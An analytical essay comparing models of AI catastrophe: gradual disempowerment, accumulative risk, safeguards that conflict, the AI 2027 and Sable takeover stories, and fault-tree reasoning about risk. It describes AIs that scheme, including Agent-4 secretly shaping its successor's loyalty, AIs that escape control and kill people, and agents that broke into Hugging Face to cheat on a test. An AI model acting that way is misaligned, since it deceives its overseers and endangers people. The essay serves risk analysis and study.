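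One of the paper's authors replied by denying that most AIs will serve individuals. Companies, states and other organisations build and deploy them, and these organisations are much less aligned with human interests than they seem. Another said that even an AI that follows its user's intentions might offer to build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, and that competition would tempt many users to accept. After seven such generations, the chance that every successor was aligned would be below 50%.

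A third respondent conceded more, mostly agreeing with the critic's starting assumptions. They expected trouble to begin with rights for AIs, and were interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes an ordinary takeover more likely. Rights would matter to the point about shareholders because an AI that could own property could keep its profits.

Other participants doubted that an obedient AI adviser would make people wise. Someone who wants to avoid conflict now, or doesn't want to question a cherished belief, may tell the AI to leave the subject alone. An AI that complies is following their preferences, even if they later regret it. Christiano had argued that people who ignore the long term lose influence only once, because others who do take advice can keep up with the AIs. But if 1% of people took advice, that one loss might reduce human influence over the future a hundredfold.

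The answer about organisations is the strongest, because it applies even when alignment works as engineers intend. But it doesn't show that nobody will benefit, and the critic's request for a concrete story is still fair. Whether influence goes to machines or to a few thousand shareholders may not matter much to most people, since they lose it either way. One participant gave the two outcomes a combined probability of about 40%, compared with about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AIs after safeguards. These figures are a personal guess, but they differ greatly from the classic picture of AI risk.

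In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička argues that real societies notice what is happening to them and organise, protest, legislate and sometimes refuse a technology altogether. Sotala's critic made much the same complaint about his maps in 2016.

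Jedlička still thinks people may be in danger, because expectations can cause a crisis by themselves. Customers who believe a rumour about a healthy bank, for example, can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He thinks fear of advanced AI could likewise produce serious social conflict before the technology arrives, even if opposition stops the slow slide.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

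The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes this contrast as one between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms that weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. In Jedlička's summary of her main example, these harms are manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

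Gradual disempowerment is accumulative, but it doesn't have to end in collapse. People could lose their influence without losing it on any particular day. Part 2 of *What failure looks like* is a mixed case, in which influence-seeking AIs spread slowly, and then a rapid chain of failures occurs during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

In accumulative risk, several harms together cause a catastrophe. No single harm is enough and not all of them have to happen, so the simple "or" and "and" models from the start of the dispute don't fit. Fault trees have a separate symbol for this, a voting gate, which requires at least a certain number of the causes below it.

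Suppose five harms each have an independent 30% chance of becoming severe, and society collapses if at least three do. The table compares this model with the two simple ones.

| Collapse requires | Chance of collapse | After ruling out one harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 83% | 76% |
| At least three | 16% | 8% |
| All five | 0.2% | 0% |

Ruling out one harm barely reduces the risk of catastrophe if any of the others is enough to cause it. In the accumulative case, ruling out one harm halves the risk, and halving the chance of every harm cuts it from 16% to about 3%. Partial progress on many harms is therefore worth much more in this case than Sotala's picture of separate pathways would suggest. The figures are based on the artificial assumption that the harms are independent. Kasirzadeh expects them to reinforce one another, which would make several of them more likely to occur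 together.

### Safeguards that work against each other

So far the calculations have assumed that closing one route leaves the others as they were. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that it can make them worse. In July 2026, Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagined that the arrival of AGI had gone very badly within a decade or so and looked for explanations. He found five overlapping families:

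- people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon;
- misaligned AI escapes human control;
- a few people gain power over everyone else;
- authoritarian countries gain power over democracies;
- a combination of lesser problems adds up to disaster, which he calls a "hot mess".

Barak thinks disaster is less likely than not, but if it comes he expects the last kind. In 2020, too, a catch-all category got the largest share, which makes it harder to know what to prepare for. Barak thinks today's models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they do a task badly or cheat at it but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. OpenAI's agents broadly fit that description when they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, which also shows that bounded misalignment can cause a lot of trouble.

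His hot mess scenario starts with job losses that people blame on AI. Public opinion sours and data centre construction slows. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients, which widens the gap between those who have AI and those who don't. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release.

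From then on, only the laboratories and the national security agencies have the best AI. Outsiders hear rumours about what it can do, and one or two accidents seem to confirm them. China stops publishing its models and begins its own secret programme. Each side fears the other, as in the race to build the hydrogen bomb, until one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

Barak offers this long chain of events as a rough outline of one possibility. As a forecast, it has all the weaknesses of the classic takeover story, but it does show how a reasonable measure can backfire. Restricting access to powerful models is an obvious response to a terrorist attack and might prevent the next one. It also concentrates the technology in a few hands and makes it harder for journalists, courts and rival governments to know what is going on.

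Barak describes the choice as one between control and distribution, and he finds similar conflicts elsewhere:

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to strong models | Misuse | Concentrated power, secret arms races |
| Pausing new models but not sales | Misalignment | A fiercer fight for customers, a lasting lead for today's largest companies |
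| Intrusive inspections to enforce a pause | Secret development | Concentrated power |
| AIs that act on their own to stop a power grab | Authoritarian rule | Unaccountable AIs |
| Deleting all records of what users do | Surveillance | Undetected misuse |

The fourth row concerns an AI's good character as a safeguard, since such an AI might refuse to help a government persecute its opponents. Barak wants AIs to have good character, but he doesn't want one to leak classified documents when it thinks the cause is just. That would leave a political decision to a machine that may have very little information about the situation. He would rather give courts, legislators and the press strong AI of their own so that they can keep up with the executive.

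The effect on the total can cancel the benefit. In the earlier example of four independent routes at 10% each, closing one lowered the total risk from 34% to 27%. But if a restriction closes the misuse route and doubles the risk from concentrated power to 20%, the total is 35%, slightly higher than the original 34%. The restriction lowers the total only if the risk from concentrated power stays below 19%. Nobody has measured how much any real restriction changes either risk, so the calculation can't settle the policy question, but it shows that a supporter of a restriction would have to estimate both changes.

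Sotala's claim that safety requires dealing with every pathway still holds. But blocking each pathway in turn can fail, because the best safeguard against one may open another. Anyone planning safeguards has to consider how each one changes the combined risk, and may have to leave a pathway partly open.

Some measures help against several dangers and have few obvious drawbacks. Barak's list includes better technical safety, stronger computer security, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, legal limits on how governments use AI, and wide distribution of AI's economic benefits. Such measures look best when nobody knows which scenario is coming. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, even technical safety may have a drawback, because organisations will hand over more of their work to AIs they trust.

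Barak is less convincing when he argues that a model reliable enough for national security or AI research can also be made safe enough for the public. A public model has up to a billion users, some of whom will try to misuse it, and his employer has a commercial interest in reaching those users. He acknowledges that public and closed deployments face different attacks, but thinks failures can go unnoticed for longer in closed ones. The Hugging Face break-in, which began inside OpenAI's own tests, supports that last point.

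For biological weapons he accepts restrictions on what models will answer, but only to "buy time", since openly available models are improving and will eventually give the same advice. The time is useful only if governments use it to detect outbreaks, speed up vaccines and screen DNA orders. Barak thinks pausing AI development has a similar problem, because a pause would not automatically give society useful time to adapt. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and they may also react slowly to a danger that builds gradually and divides voters.

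## Single scenarios in "AI 2027" and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Most of the routes described so far take only a few lines to state. Sotala's table, for example, lists a source of power and a way to autonomy, but not who does what and when. Two works from 2025 each tell one story at length. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the coming years almost month by month. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025) is a book that includes a story of human extinction, but its argument doesn't depend on that story.

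### The story of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Their story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

1. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI makes its research on algorithms 50% faster.
2. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model, which keeps its own leading company close behind.
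3. In March, OpenBrain automates programming, and its research runs at four times the normal speed. By September a new model, Agent-4, has raised this to fifty times.
4. Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. It comes to want success, knowledge and influence, and treats the rules its makers wrote as an annoyance. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.
5. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this, and somebody leaks their memo. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to continue, with inconclusive evidence and a Chinese rival two months behind.

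The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI becomes superintelligent by December 2027, wins the trust of the government and directs a huge expansion of robot factories. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain returns to AIs whose reasoning people can read, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power.

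In "AI 2027", Agent-4 never breaks out of its data centre because its makers keep giving it more responsibility, so it has no reason to escape. In Sotala's table, this combines a release for economic and military reasons with an adviser that people stop questioning. The scenario is a single story, but it differs from the classic takeover, and making the data centre impossible for any AI to escape would change very little in it.

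### Why the authors wrote one story

*AI 2027* says that "claims about the future are often frustratingly vague," so it tries to be concrete, even though this means depicting only one of many possible futures. It compares this approach to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which expose questions that a general discussion would miss, even though no planner expects a real war to follow the game. Its authors ran about 25 such exercises and received comments from more than 100 people.

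In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland gave an example of what he and his co-authors learned. They tried to write a good ending that would still work if solving alignment took longer than a few months, but struggled to make the international politics it required believable. So the published slowdown ending depends on luck, and Lifland says his co-authors agree. A list could include "governments agree to a long pause" as one line without showing the difficulty. But three or four writers failing to imagine such an agreement is weak evidence that it can't happen.

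Lifland also mentioned that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step can end up with an unlikely story, because it is too calm. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, this writer will leave it out every time, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about 67%. He thought *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, though adding more would have given critics more to call far-fetched.

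### How probable they thought it was

The authors don't seem to have published a probability for the whole story. They chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, and filled in the rest knowing that much of it would be wrong. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals they chose for the AI. Many of the authors put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at close to 50%, and Lifland's own estimate is now lower.

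The date was also less certain than the title suggests. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo gave even odds to it happening by 2028, and the others had later even-odds dates. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still give 65% to the years after it. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", a future faster than about four out of five.

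*AI 2027* is therefore extremely improbable as a prediction of every detail, and its authors agree. It has far more burdensome details than the takeover story Sotala's critics complained about. The defence is that most of them don't matter to the outcome. If the AI had a slightly different goal, or if a spy stole the model in April instead of February, the rest could go much the same way. A sceptic needs to attack the few steps that the ending does depend on, such as the speed of automated research and the failure to notice or correct the AI's goals.

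### Checking the story against 2025

A detailed story can be wrong in ways that anyone can see. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Overall, the numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on pace.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
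|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors could then correct the story instead of discarding it. "AI 2027" begins in April 2025 and reaches the start of 2027 after 21 months. At 0.65 of that pace, this takes about 32 months, which moves the start of the rapid takeoff to the end of 2027 and its end from December 2027 to the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors estimated a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They have since said that revenue is further ahead of the scenario and that valuations roughly match it again.

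The overall figure is approximate. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 0.75. The grade for METR's time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete, depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The low grade for AI's effect on research speed is mainly due to a lower estimate of that effect in early 2025.

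One of the scenario's wrong predictions affects its plot. In the story, one company is well ahead of its American competitors, so a single committee can decide to slow down. With rivals a month or two behind, that committee would also have to persuade several other companies to slow down.

Some of the looser predictions can also be checked. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that people would be frightened by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, which fits the incidents of 2026. Kokotajlo had also written a less detailed scenario in August 2021, before ChatGPT, that correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though by the authors' own account it also got many things wrong. A list of successes that the forecaster chose is weaker evidence than a grade for every prediction.

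Nobody can yet grade whether the AIs will be misaligned, which is the part of the story that makes it a catastrophe. A reader pointed out in the discussion under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that alignment has no measure comparable to test scores or revenue. *AI 2027* implies that the question will be hard to settle, since its researchers still can't prove what Agent-4's goals are by the time the committee votes. The grading tests how fast AI is developing, and many scenarios, good and bad, share that pace. A world could therefore match every forecast about revenue and computing power and then turn out well.

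### Treating the story as the whole case

Lifland was surprised by how much attention the year 2027 received. Some readers treated it as the authors' central forecast, and others objected that it wasn't. In January 2026 the trade publication eWeek covered Kokotajlo's later dates in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). Later that month the AI Futures Project published a post correcting "common misunderstandings" about its timelines. In the AXRP interview Lifland said Kokotajlo now gave even odds of AGI by 2030, two years later than before, but still considered some year around 2028 or 2029 the most likely. Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

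A later date helps if people use the extra time, but it doesn't change the chain of causes described in "AI 2027". If automated research leads to a misaligned superintelligence in 2031, the scenario will have been wrong only about the date.

A blogger called titotal made a more technical criticism, finding faults in the model behind the dates in "AI 2027" and questioning the value of such forecasts. AXRP quotes Lifland as saying that titotal "did make some good points", which were used to adjust the model. Lifland rejected nearly all of the criticism of the exercise itself. He has a point, since titotal could find the faults only because "AI 2027" published a model with numbers in it. But titotal's worry is reasonable too, because readers may have trusted a precise date with a model behind it more than they would have trusted a rough guess.

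*My AI Predictions for 2027*, another critic's forecast, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The break-in at Hugging Face already casts doubt on the first prediction, although people can dispute what counts as "scary" in a way they can't dispute a score of 85% on a programming test.

To encourage more replies of this sort, "AI 2027" offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios. Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

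### An end point without a path

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its makers' control, gathers money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on it. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible extinction scenario and say the real course of events would be different.

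The argument itself relies on a distinction between easy and hard predictions. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted ten minutes later, but nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be. Similarly, a beginner playing the best chess program can predict that the program will win, but not which moves it will make, since anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does.

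"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" first predicts defeat from the strength of the AI as an opponent, and the probability of any particular route follows from that prediction. This differs from a single story, which depends on every one of its steps happening, and from a list of routes, which adds up their probabilities.

Suppose there are twenty ways in which a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and a forecaster who has no idea which it would choose gives each of them 4%, for a total of 80%. If the AI is looking for a way to win, closing one route leaves the risk at 80%, because the AI will take one of the other nineteen. Subtracting 4% for the closed route, as the usual reading of a list suggests, would wrongly lower the risk to 76%. The 4% described the forecaster's ignorance about the AI's choice, so it shifts to the remaining routes. Safeguards would help only if they closed nearly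 every good option or prevented anyone from building such an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for prevention, through an international ban.

This also differs from Soares's 2022 model, which listed the many things people would have to get right in order to survive.

### How much the comparisons prove

The ice cube and the chess game support different parts of the argument. Ice melts because nearly all possible arrangements of the molecules are lukewarm water. The matching claim about AI is that nearly all the goals training might produce would leave no room for humans. Physicists can count arrangements of molecules, but nobody knows how to count goals, or how strongly training favours the ones people want.

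The chess game supports the claim that humanity would lose a conflict. Chess programs have proved superior in thousands of games played by fixed rules from equal positions. An AI that turned against humanity would start with far fewer resources, because people would own the factories and power stations. A grandmaster would beat the best chess program if the program started without its queen and both rooks. How far intelligence can make up for a bad position is an empirical question, and *AI 2027* avoids it by having people hand the factories to the AI before the conflict.

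Some readers of the book also objected that it treats a superintelligence as one mind with a fixed purpose. They argued that identical AIs in different places might not act together, just as two copies of the same chess program can play against each other. Others replied that exact copies of one mind would cooperate much more easily than people do, but neither analogy settles the question.

The claim about the end point still depends on three steps. Once somebody builds a superintelligence, it must end up with goals nobody chose, it must win against humans, and its goals must lead to human extinction. Even if each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is only about 51%. Having many possible paths makes the second step more likely, but not the other two.

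People who otherwise agree differ on the third link. Lifland accepts that a misaligned superintelligence could take control, but gives it less than a 50% chance of killing everyone. He argues that moving people out of the way would take so little effort that it might keep them alive if it cared about them even slightly. Permanent loss of control is therefore easier to predict than extinction, because more possible futures fit it, but "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" predicts extinction in its title.

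In a review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in AI ability that it does little to defend. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the main argument doesn't need such a leap. This problem is common when a book combines a story with a general argument. Sable's rise is rapid, and a reader may reasonably wonder whether the argument depends on that speed or whether it is only part of the plot.

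A single coherent story, however improbable, can answer someone who can't see how a computer program could ever harm anyone, because it shows that a path to harm exists. It doesn't support the claim that some path would almost certainly succeed, and refuting Sable's pandemic doesn't weaken that claim.

Because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves open how the disaster would come about, very little could count against its prediction beforehand. It has no near-term target that it could miss, such as the one *AI 2027* set for revenue in 2025. Readers can test the book's premises only indirectly, for instance by watching whether training gives AIs goals that their makers didn't intend. The incidents of 2026 show agents cheating and breaking rules to finish a task, which is compatible with the book's account but also with Barak's much milder "bounded misalignment".

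### Nielsen's use of a concrete pathway

A story can also help to find out what an argument depends on. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, begins with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, says this isn't meant to convince anyone. He uses it to go through the objections one at a time:

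- **The AI would refuse.** Some developers will build AIs without such limits, and others can remove them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be much more helpful with dangerous viruses.
- **Such a virus may be impossible.** Nobody knows for sure, but researchers once accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every vaccinated mouse it infected.
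- **Nobody wants to end the world.** Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, tried to, and police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people.
- **Society would stop it.** Governments could screen orders for DNA and watch for suspicious groups, with help from superintelligent AIs of their own.

Nielsen considers the last objection the best. Institutions have adapted to thousands of earlier inventions, and he thinks they will keep doing so in the short term, but the objection requires dangers to grow slowly enough for them to adapt. His argument now depends on whether any cheap technology exists that could destroy civilisation, and whether superintelligence would find it before people had a defence. It no longer depends on the cult or the virus, and he names two other candidates, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules and nuclear weapons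 that are easy to make.

Nielsen's main complaint is about single stories. Many people find it implausible that an AI would turn against its makers, and he thinks this has led them to dismiss existential risk altogether. In his view, the underlying danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone, which would remain even if every AI followed its instructions. If he is right, a warning that relies on one famous scenario can leave some people less worried than they should be, because they reject the scenario without considering other routes to disaster.

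### Vividness and coverage

Lifland thinks a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. Rodriguez and Cox say millions have read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president, JD Vance. That supports Lifland's second point, but it doesn't show how many readers changed their minds or whether they did so for good reasons.

Psychologists have some evidence that stories persuade. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more closely their beliefs, such as how safe malls are, matched the story, whether the researchers had labelled it fact or fiction. This is a correlation, and the story had nothing to do with technology, but it suggests that a gripping scenario can raise a reader's estimate of a danger without giving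 any new evidence for it, much as the conjunction fallacy would lead us to expect.

One remedy is to write several scenarios. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* has five, each with two endings. In one, "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits, models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026 and American investment stalls. Readers of *AI 2027* can see from it that the future might go another way. Anyone can also check its claims, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving faster since October 2025 counts against the scenario. A set of scenarios covers more possibilities in somewhat less detail, but five still leave out most of Sotala's combinations.

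*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the same team as *AI 2027*, uses the same method to describe a future they want. The United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Readers can ask the same questions about a detailed good outcome as about a bad one, such as who would inspect the data centres and why each government would keep its word. A scenario for survival also has to get every necessary step right, so here the people proposing the plan are the ones who have to defend a long chain of steps.

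## Whether the routes are independent

Nearly all the accounts of AI catastrophe described so far join some conditions with "and" and others with "or". They differ in which conditions they join each way, and they don't all end in the same outcome. In the table below, the routes to power come from Sotala's first post of 2016, the combinations from his 2018 chapter, and ASI-PATH from Barrett and Baum.

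| Account | Joined by "or" | Still required ("and") | Probabilities | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic takeover | Nothing | Every step, from building an AGI to using its advantage | None | AI rules the world |
| Routes to power | Three sudden routes and a gradual one | Somebody builds a general AI, and it stops serving people | None | AI powerful enough to threaten humanity |
| Combinations of 2018 | Nine sources of capability, nine ways to autonomy | The AI acts harmfully | None | At least ten million deaths |
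| ASI-PATH | Seven seed AIs, six takeoffs, many ways for safety work to fail | Six conditions | None at first, illustrative ones later | Major global catastrophe |
| Carlsmith's chain | Nothing explicitly | Six premises | 5%, later more than 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
| Soares's survival chain | Sixteen ways to fail | AGI arrives, and a failure leads to ruin | Over 90% in total | Ruin within our lifetimes |
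| Survey of 2020 | Six explanations | AI has already caused the catastrophe | Shares of the risk, not its size | Existential catastrophe |
| *AI 2027* | Two endings | Automated research, harmful goals, failure to correct them | None for the whole story | Extinction in one ending |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Any path a superintelligence finds | Somebody builds it, it has goals nobody chose, it wins, and its goals lead to extinction | Close to certain once somebody builds it | Extinction |

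The probabilities are hard to compare because they refer to different outcomes. A disaster that kills twenty million people but leaves humanity in control counts as a catastrophe in Sotala's chapter but not in Carlsmith's chain. Barrett and Baum leave "major global catastrophe" undefined because the definition depends on moral questions such as the value of distant future generations. Anyone combining the probabilities of several routes has to choose one outcome and one deadline first. Otherwise, routes that lead only to a smaller disaster can seem to support a prediction of extinction.

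### Premises that many routes share

Many routes share three premises: somebody builds a very capable AI, its goals lead it to harm people, and people fail to stop it in time. Routes that rely on the same uncertain premise aren't independent, but some routes don't depend on all three.

| Route | Very capable general AI | AI has harmful goals | People fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
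| Owner releases an AI for profit, and it later takes over | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doomsday cult directs an obedient superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Terrorist uses a narrow tool to design a virus | No | No | Yes |

The classic takeover and the release for profit differ in how the AI gets free, but neither would happen if the AI had good goals. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful goals, so the AI doesn't need its own. A narrow tool could cause a catastrophe without general intelligence, and Sotala writes that crucial capabilities could emerge at any stage between today's narrow AI and superintelligence. Giving AIs good goals would therefore stop only two of the five routes in the table.

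Every route requires people to fail to stop it, almost by definition, but they would have to fail at different tasks, such as retraining an AI, catching a terrorist or keeping voters influential. People might succeed at one and fail at another. The failures would be closely connected only if they had a common cause, such as the general incompetence that Soares expects.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several systems that were supposed to be independent. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives an example from the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The reactor had five emergency cooling systems, but their electrical cables ran close together and a single fire damaged all five. If each system had an independent 10% chance of failing, all five would fail together once in 100,000 cases. Adding a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire that disables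 them all would make joint failure about a hundred times as likely.

Safeguards against AI can have the same weakness. The monitoring flaw that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI in 2026 would have weakened every safeguard that relied on that monitoring.

Some common causes make one condition for catastrophe more likely and another less likely. Barrett and Baum point out that if somebody builds a seed AI early, its takeoff may be slower and easier to contain, but people will have had less time to make its goals safe. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely. With early arrival, containment has a 30% chance of failing and goal safety a 70% chance, and with late arrival these figures are reversed. Each safeguard then fails half the time overall. If the failures are otherwise independent, both happen together 21% of the time, compared with 25% if timing had no effect on them.

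### Four routes behind one premise

The earlier example had four independent routes to disaster at 10% each, with a total risk of 34%. Suppose instead that all four require a premise with a 20% probability, such as that advanced AIs have harmful goals. Each route has a separate 50% chance of leading to disaster if the premise is true, and no chance if it is false.

Each route still has a 10% probability overall (20% × 50%). But the total is different:

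0.20 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 18.75%

The total is lower when the routes share the premise because they tend to succeed together. In both versions, the average number of successful routes is 0.4. But when a disaster happens, an average of about 2.1 routes succeed if they share the premise, compared with 1.2 if they are independent. One successful route is enough for a disaster, so any others that succeed with it don't raise the total.

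| Measure | Total risk, independent routes | Total risk, shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 18.75% |
| Block one route | 27% | 17.5% |
| Block two routes | 19% | 15% |
| Block three routes | 10% | 10% |
| Halve the probability of the premise | – | 9.4% |

When the routes share a premise, blocking one of them reduces the total risk very little. Halving the probability of the premise halves the total risk, which is a slightly larger reduction than blocking three of the four routes would achieve. Dependence therefore weakens the claim that many routes make disaster likely, but it strengthens the case for working on what the routes have in common. That work may still be hard. If halving the premise's probability takes ten times as much effort as blocking a route, then blocking all four routes takes less effort and removes the whole risk, provided the list of routes is complete.

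The shared premise limits the total risk, as the conditions at the top of ASI-PATH do. With a hundred routes instead of four, the risk would be almost exactly 20%. But a premise limits the total and connects the routes only while people doubt it. If the 20% premise proved true, the routes would become independent and the total risk from the original four would jump to 94%. Whether anyone can build very capable AI was much more doubtful in 2016 than it is now, so this premise limits the total less than it did when Sotala wrote his first posts.

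A route that doesn't depend on the shared premise matters more than its own probability suggests. Suppose three of the routes share the premise, and the fourth, misuse, is independent of it and has a probability of 10%. The total risk is then about 26%. Misuse is no more probable than any of the other routes, but blocking it lowers the total to 17.5%, while blocking one of the other three lowers it only to 23.5%. Even halving the probability of the shared premise leaves a total of 17.9%.

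These figures ignore the conflicts between safeguards that Barak describes.

### Blocking a route and refuting it

The original disjunctive claim is that refuting one route to disaster does not refute the others. If the routes share a premise, this depends on whether the refutation undermines that premise.

If somebody builds a container that no AI can escape, this blocks one route but gives no evidence about the AI's goals, so in the example with four connected routes the risk falls from 18.75% to 17.5%. If people instead learn that the escape route will not lead to disaster, even though nobody has done anything to prevent it, one possible explanation is that AIs don't have harmful goals. The probability of the shared premise then falls from 20% to about 11%, and the risk from the other three routes is 9.7%. If the four routes were independent, the remaining risk would be 27% in both cases.

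If a sceptic doubts the classic takeover because they think AIs will not want power, their objection applies to several routes, and the disjunctive reply doesn't answer it. An objection based on good computer security applies only to the classic takeover.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

All of this requires people to judge how probable each route is, and their judgments depend partly on how the routes are listed. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this using the example of a car that fails to start.

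College students saw a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six kinds of causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. A seventh category covered all other problems. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each category caused.

Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the six causes missing. The instructions told every group that the chart probably didn't cover all possibilities. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The table uses the figures Slovic and colleagues published in 1980, which include a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics.

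| Group | Causes missing from the tree | Share given to "other" | Share if "other" had included the missing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students mostly divided the omitted causes' share of failures among the causes they could see. For example, students whose tree left out the starting and ignition systems attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% for those who saw the full tree.

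The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into "other", while students who saw the same incomplete tree moved only about one-sixth. Still, the groups were small, and even the mechanics overlooked most of what the tree left out.

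A second study with the car is more relevant to AI risk, because people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. Leaving routes off a list can therefore lower people's estimate of the total danger, as well as change how they divide it among the routes. Sotala gave a similar reason for listing several scenarios: people who focus on one are more likely to miss the others.

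The experiments compared groups with each other rather than with repair records. They therefore show that people's answers depended on the diagram when they should not have, but not which estimates were correct.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, returned to the problem to test three explanations:

- **Availability.** People don't think of causes they can't see.
- **Ambiguity.** They aren't sure where a cause belongs, so they may put a missing one under a heading that is still there.
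- **Credibility.** They trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes.

A reader who forgets about missing routes would need to be reminded of them, while a reader who trusts an expert's diagram too much would need to be told how incomplete it is.

For AI, the results suggest that people may give too little weight to the "other" entries in ASI-PATH and to Sotala's "something else". Respondents to the 2020 survey gave "other scenarios" the largest share, but nobody knows whether that share was large enough.

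### Why naming routes makes them seem more likely

A complete list can also distort people's judgement. *Fault Trees* reports that people judged a branch to be more important when they saw it split in two. If the 2020 survey had divided misuse into biological attacks, cyberattacks and surveillance, respondents might have given misuse a larger share. But adding detail to the paper's whole car tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, so a long list doesn't automatically seem alarming.

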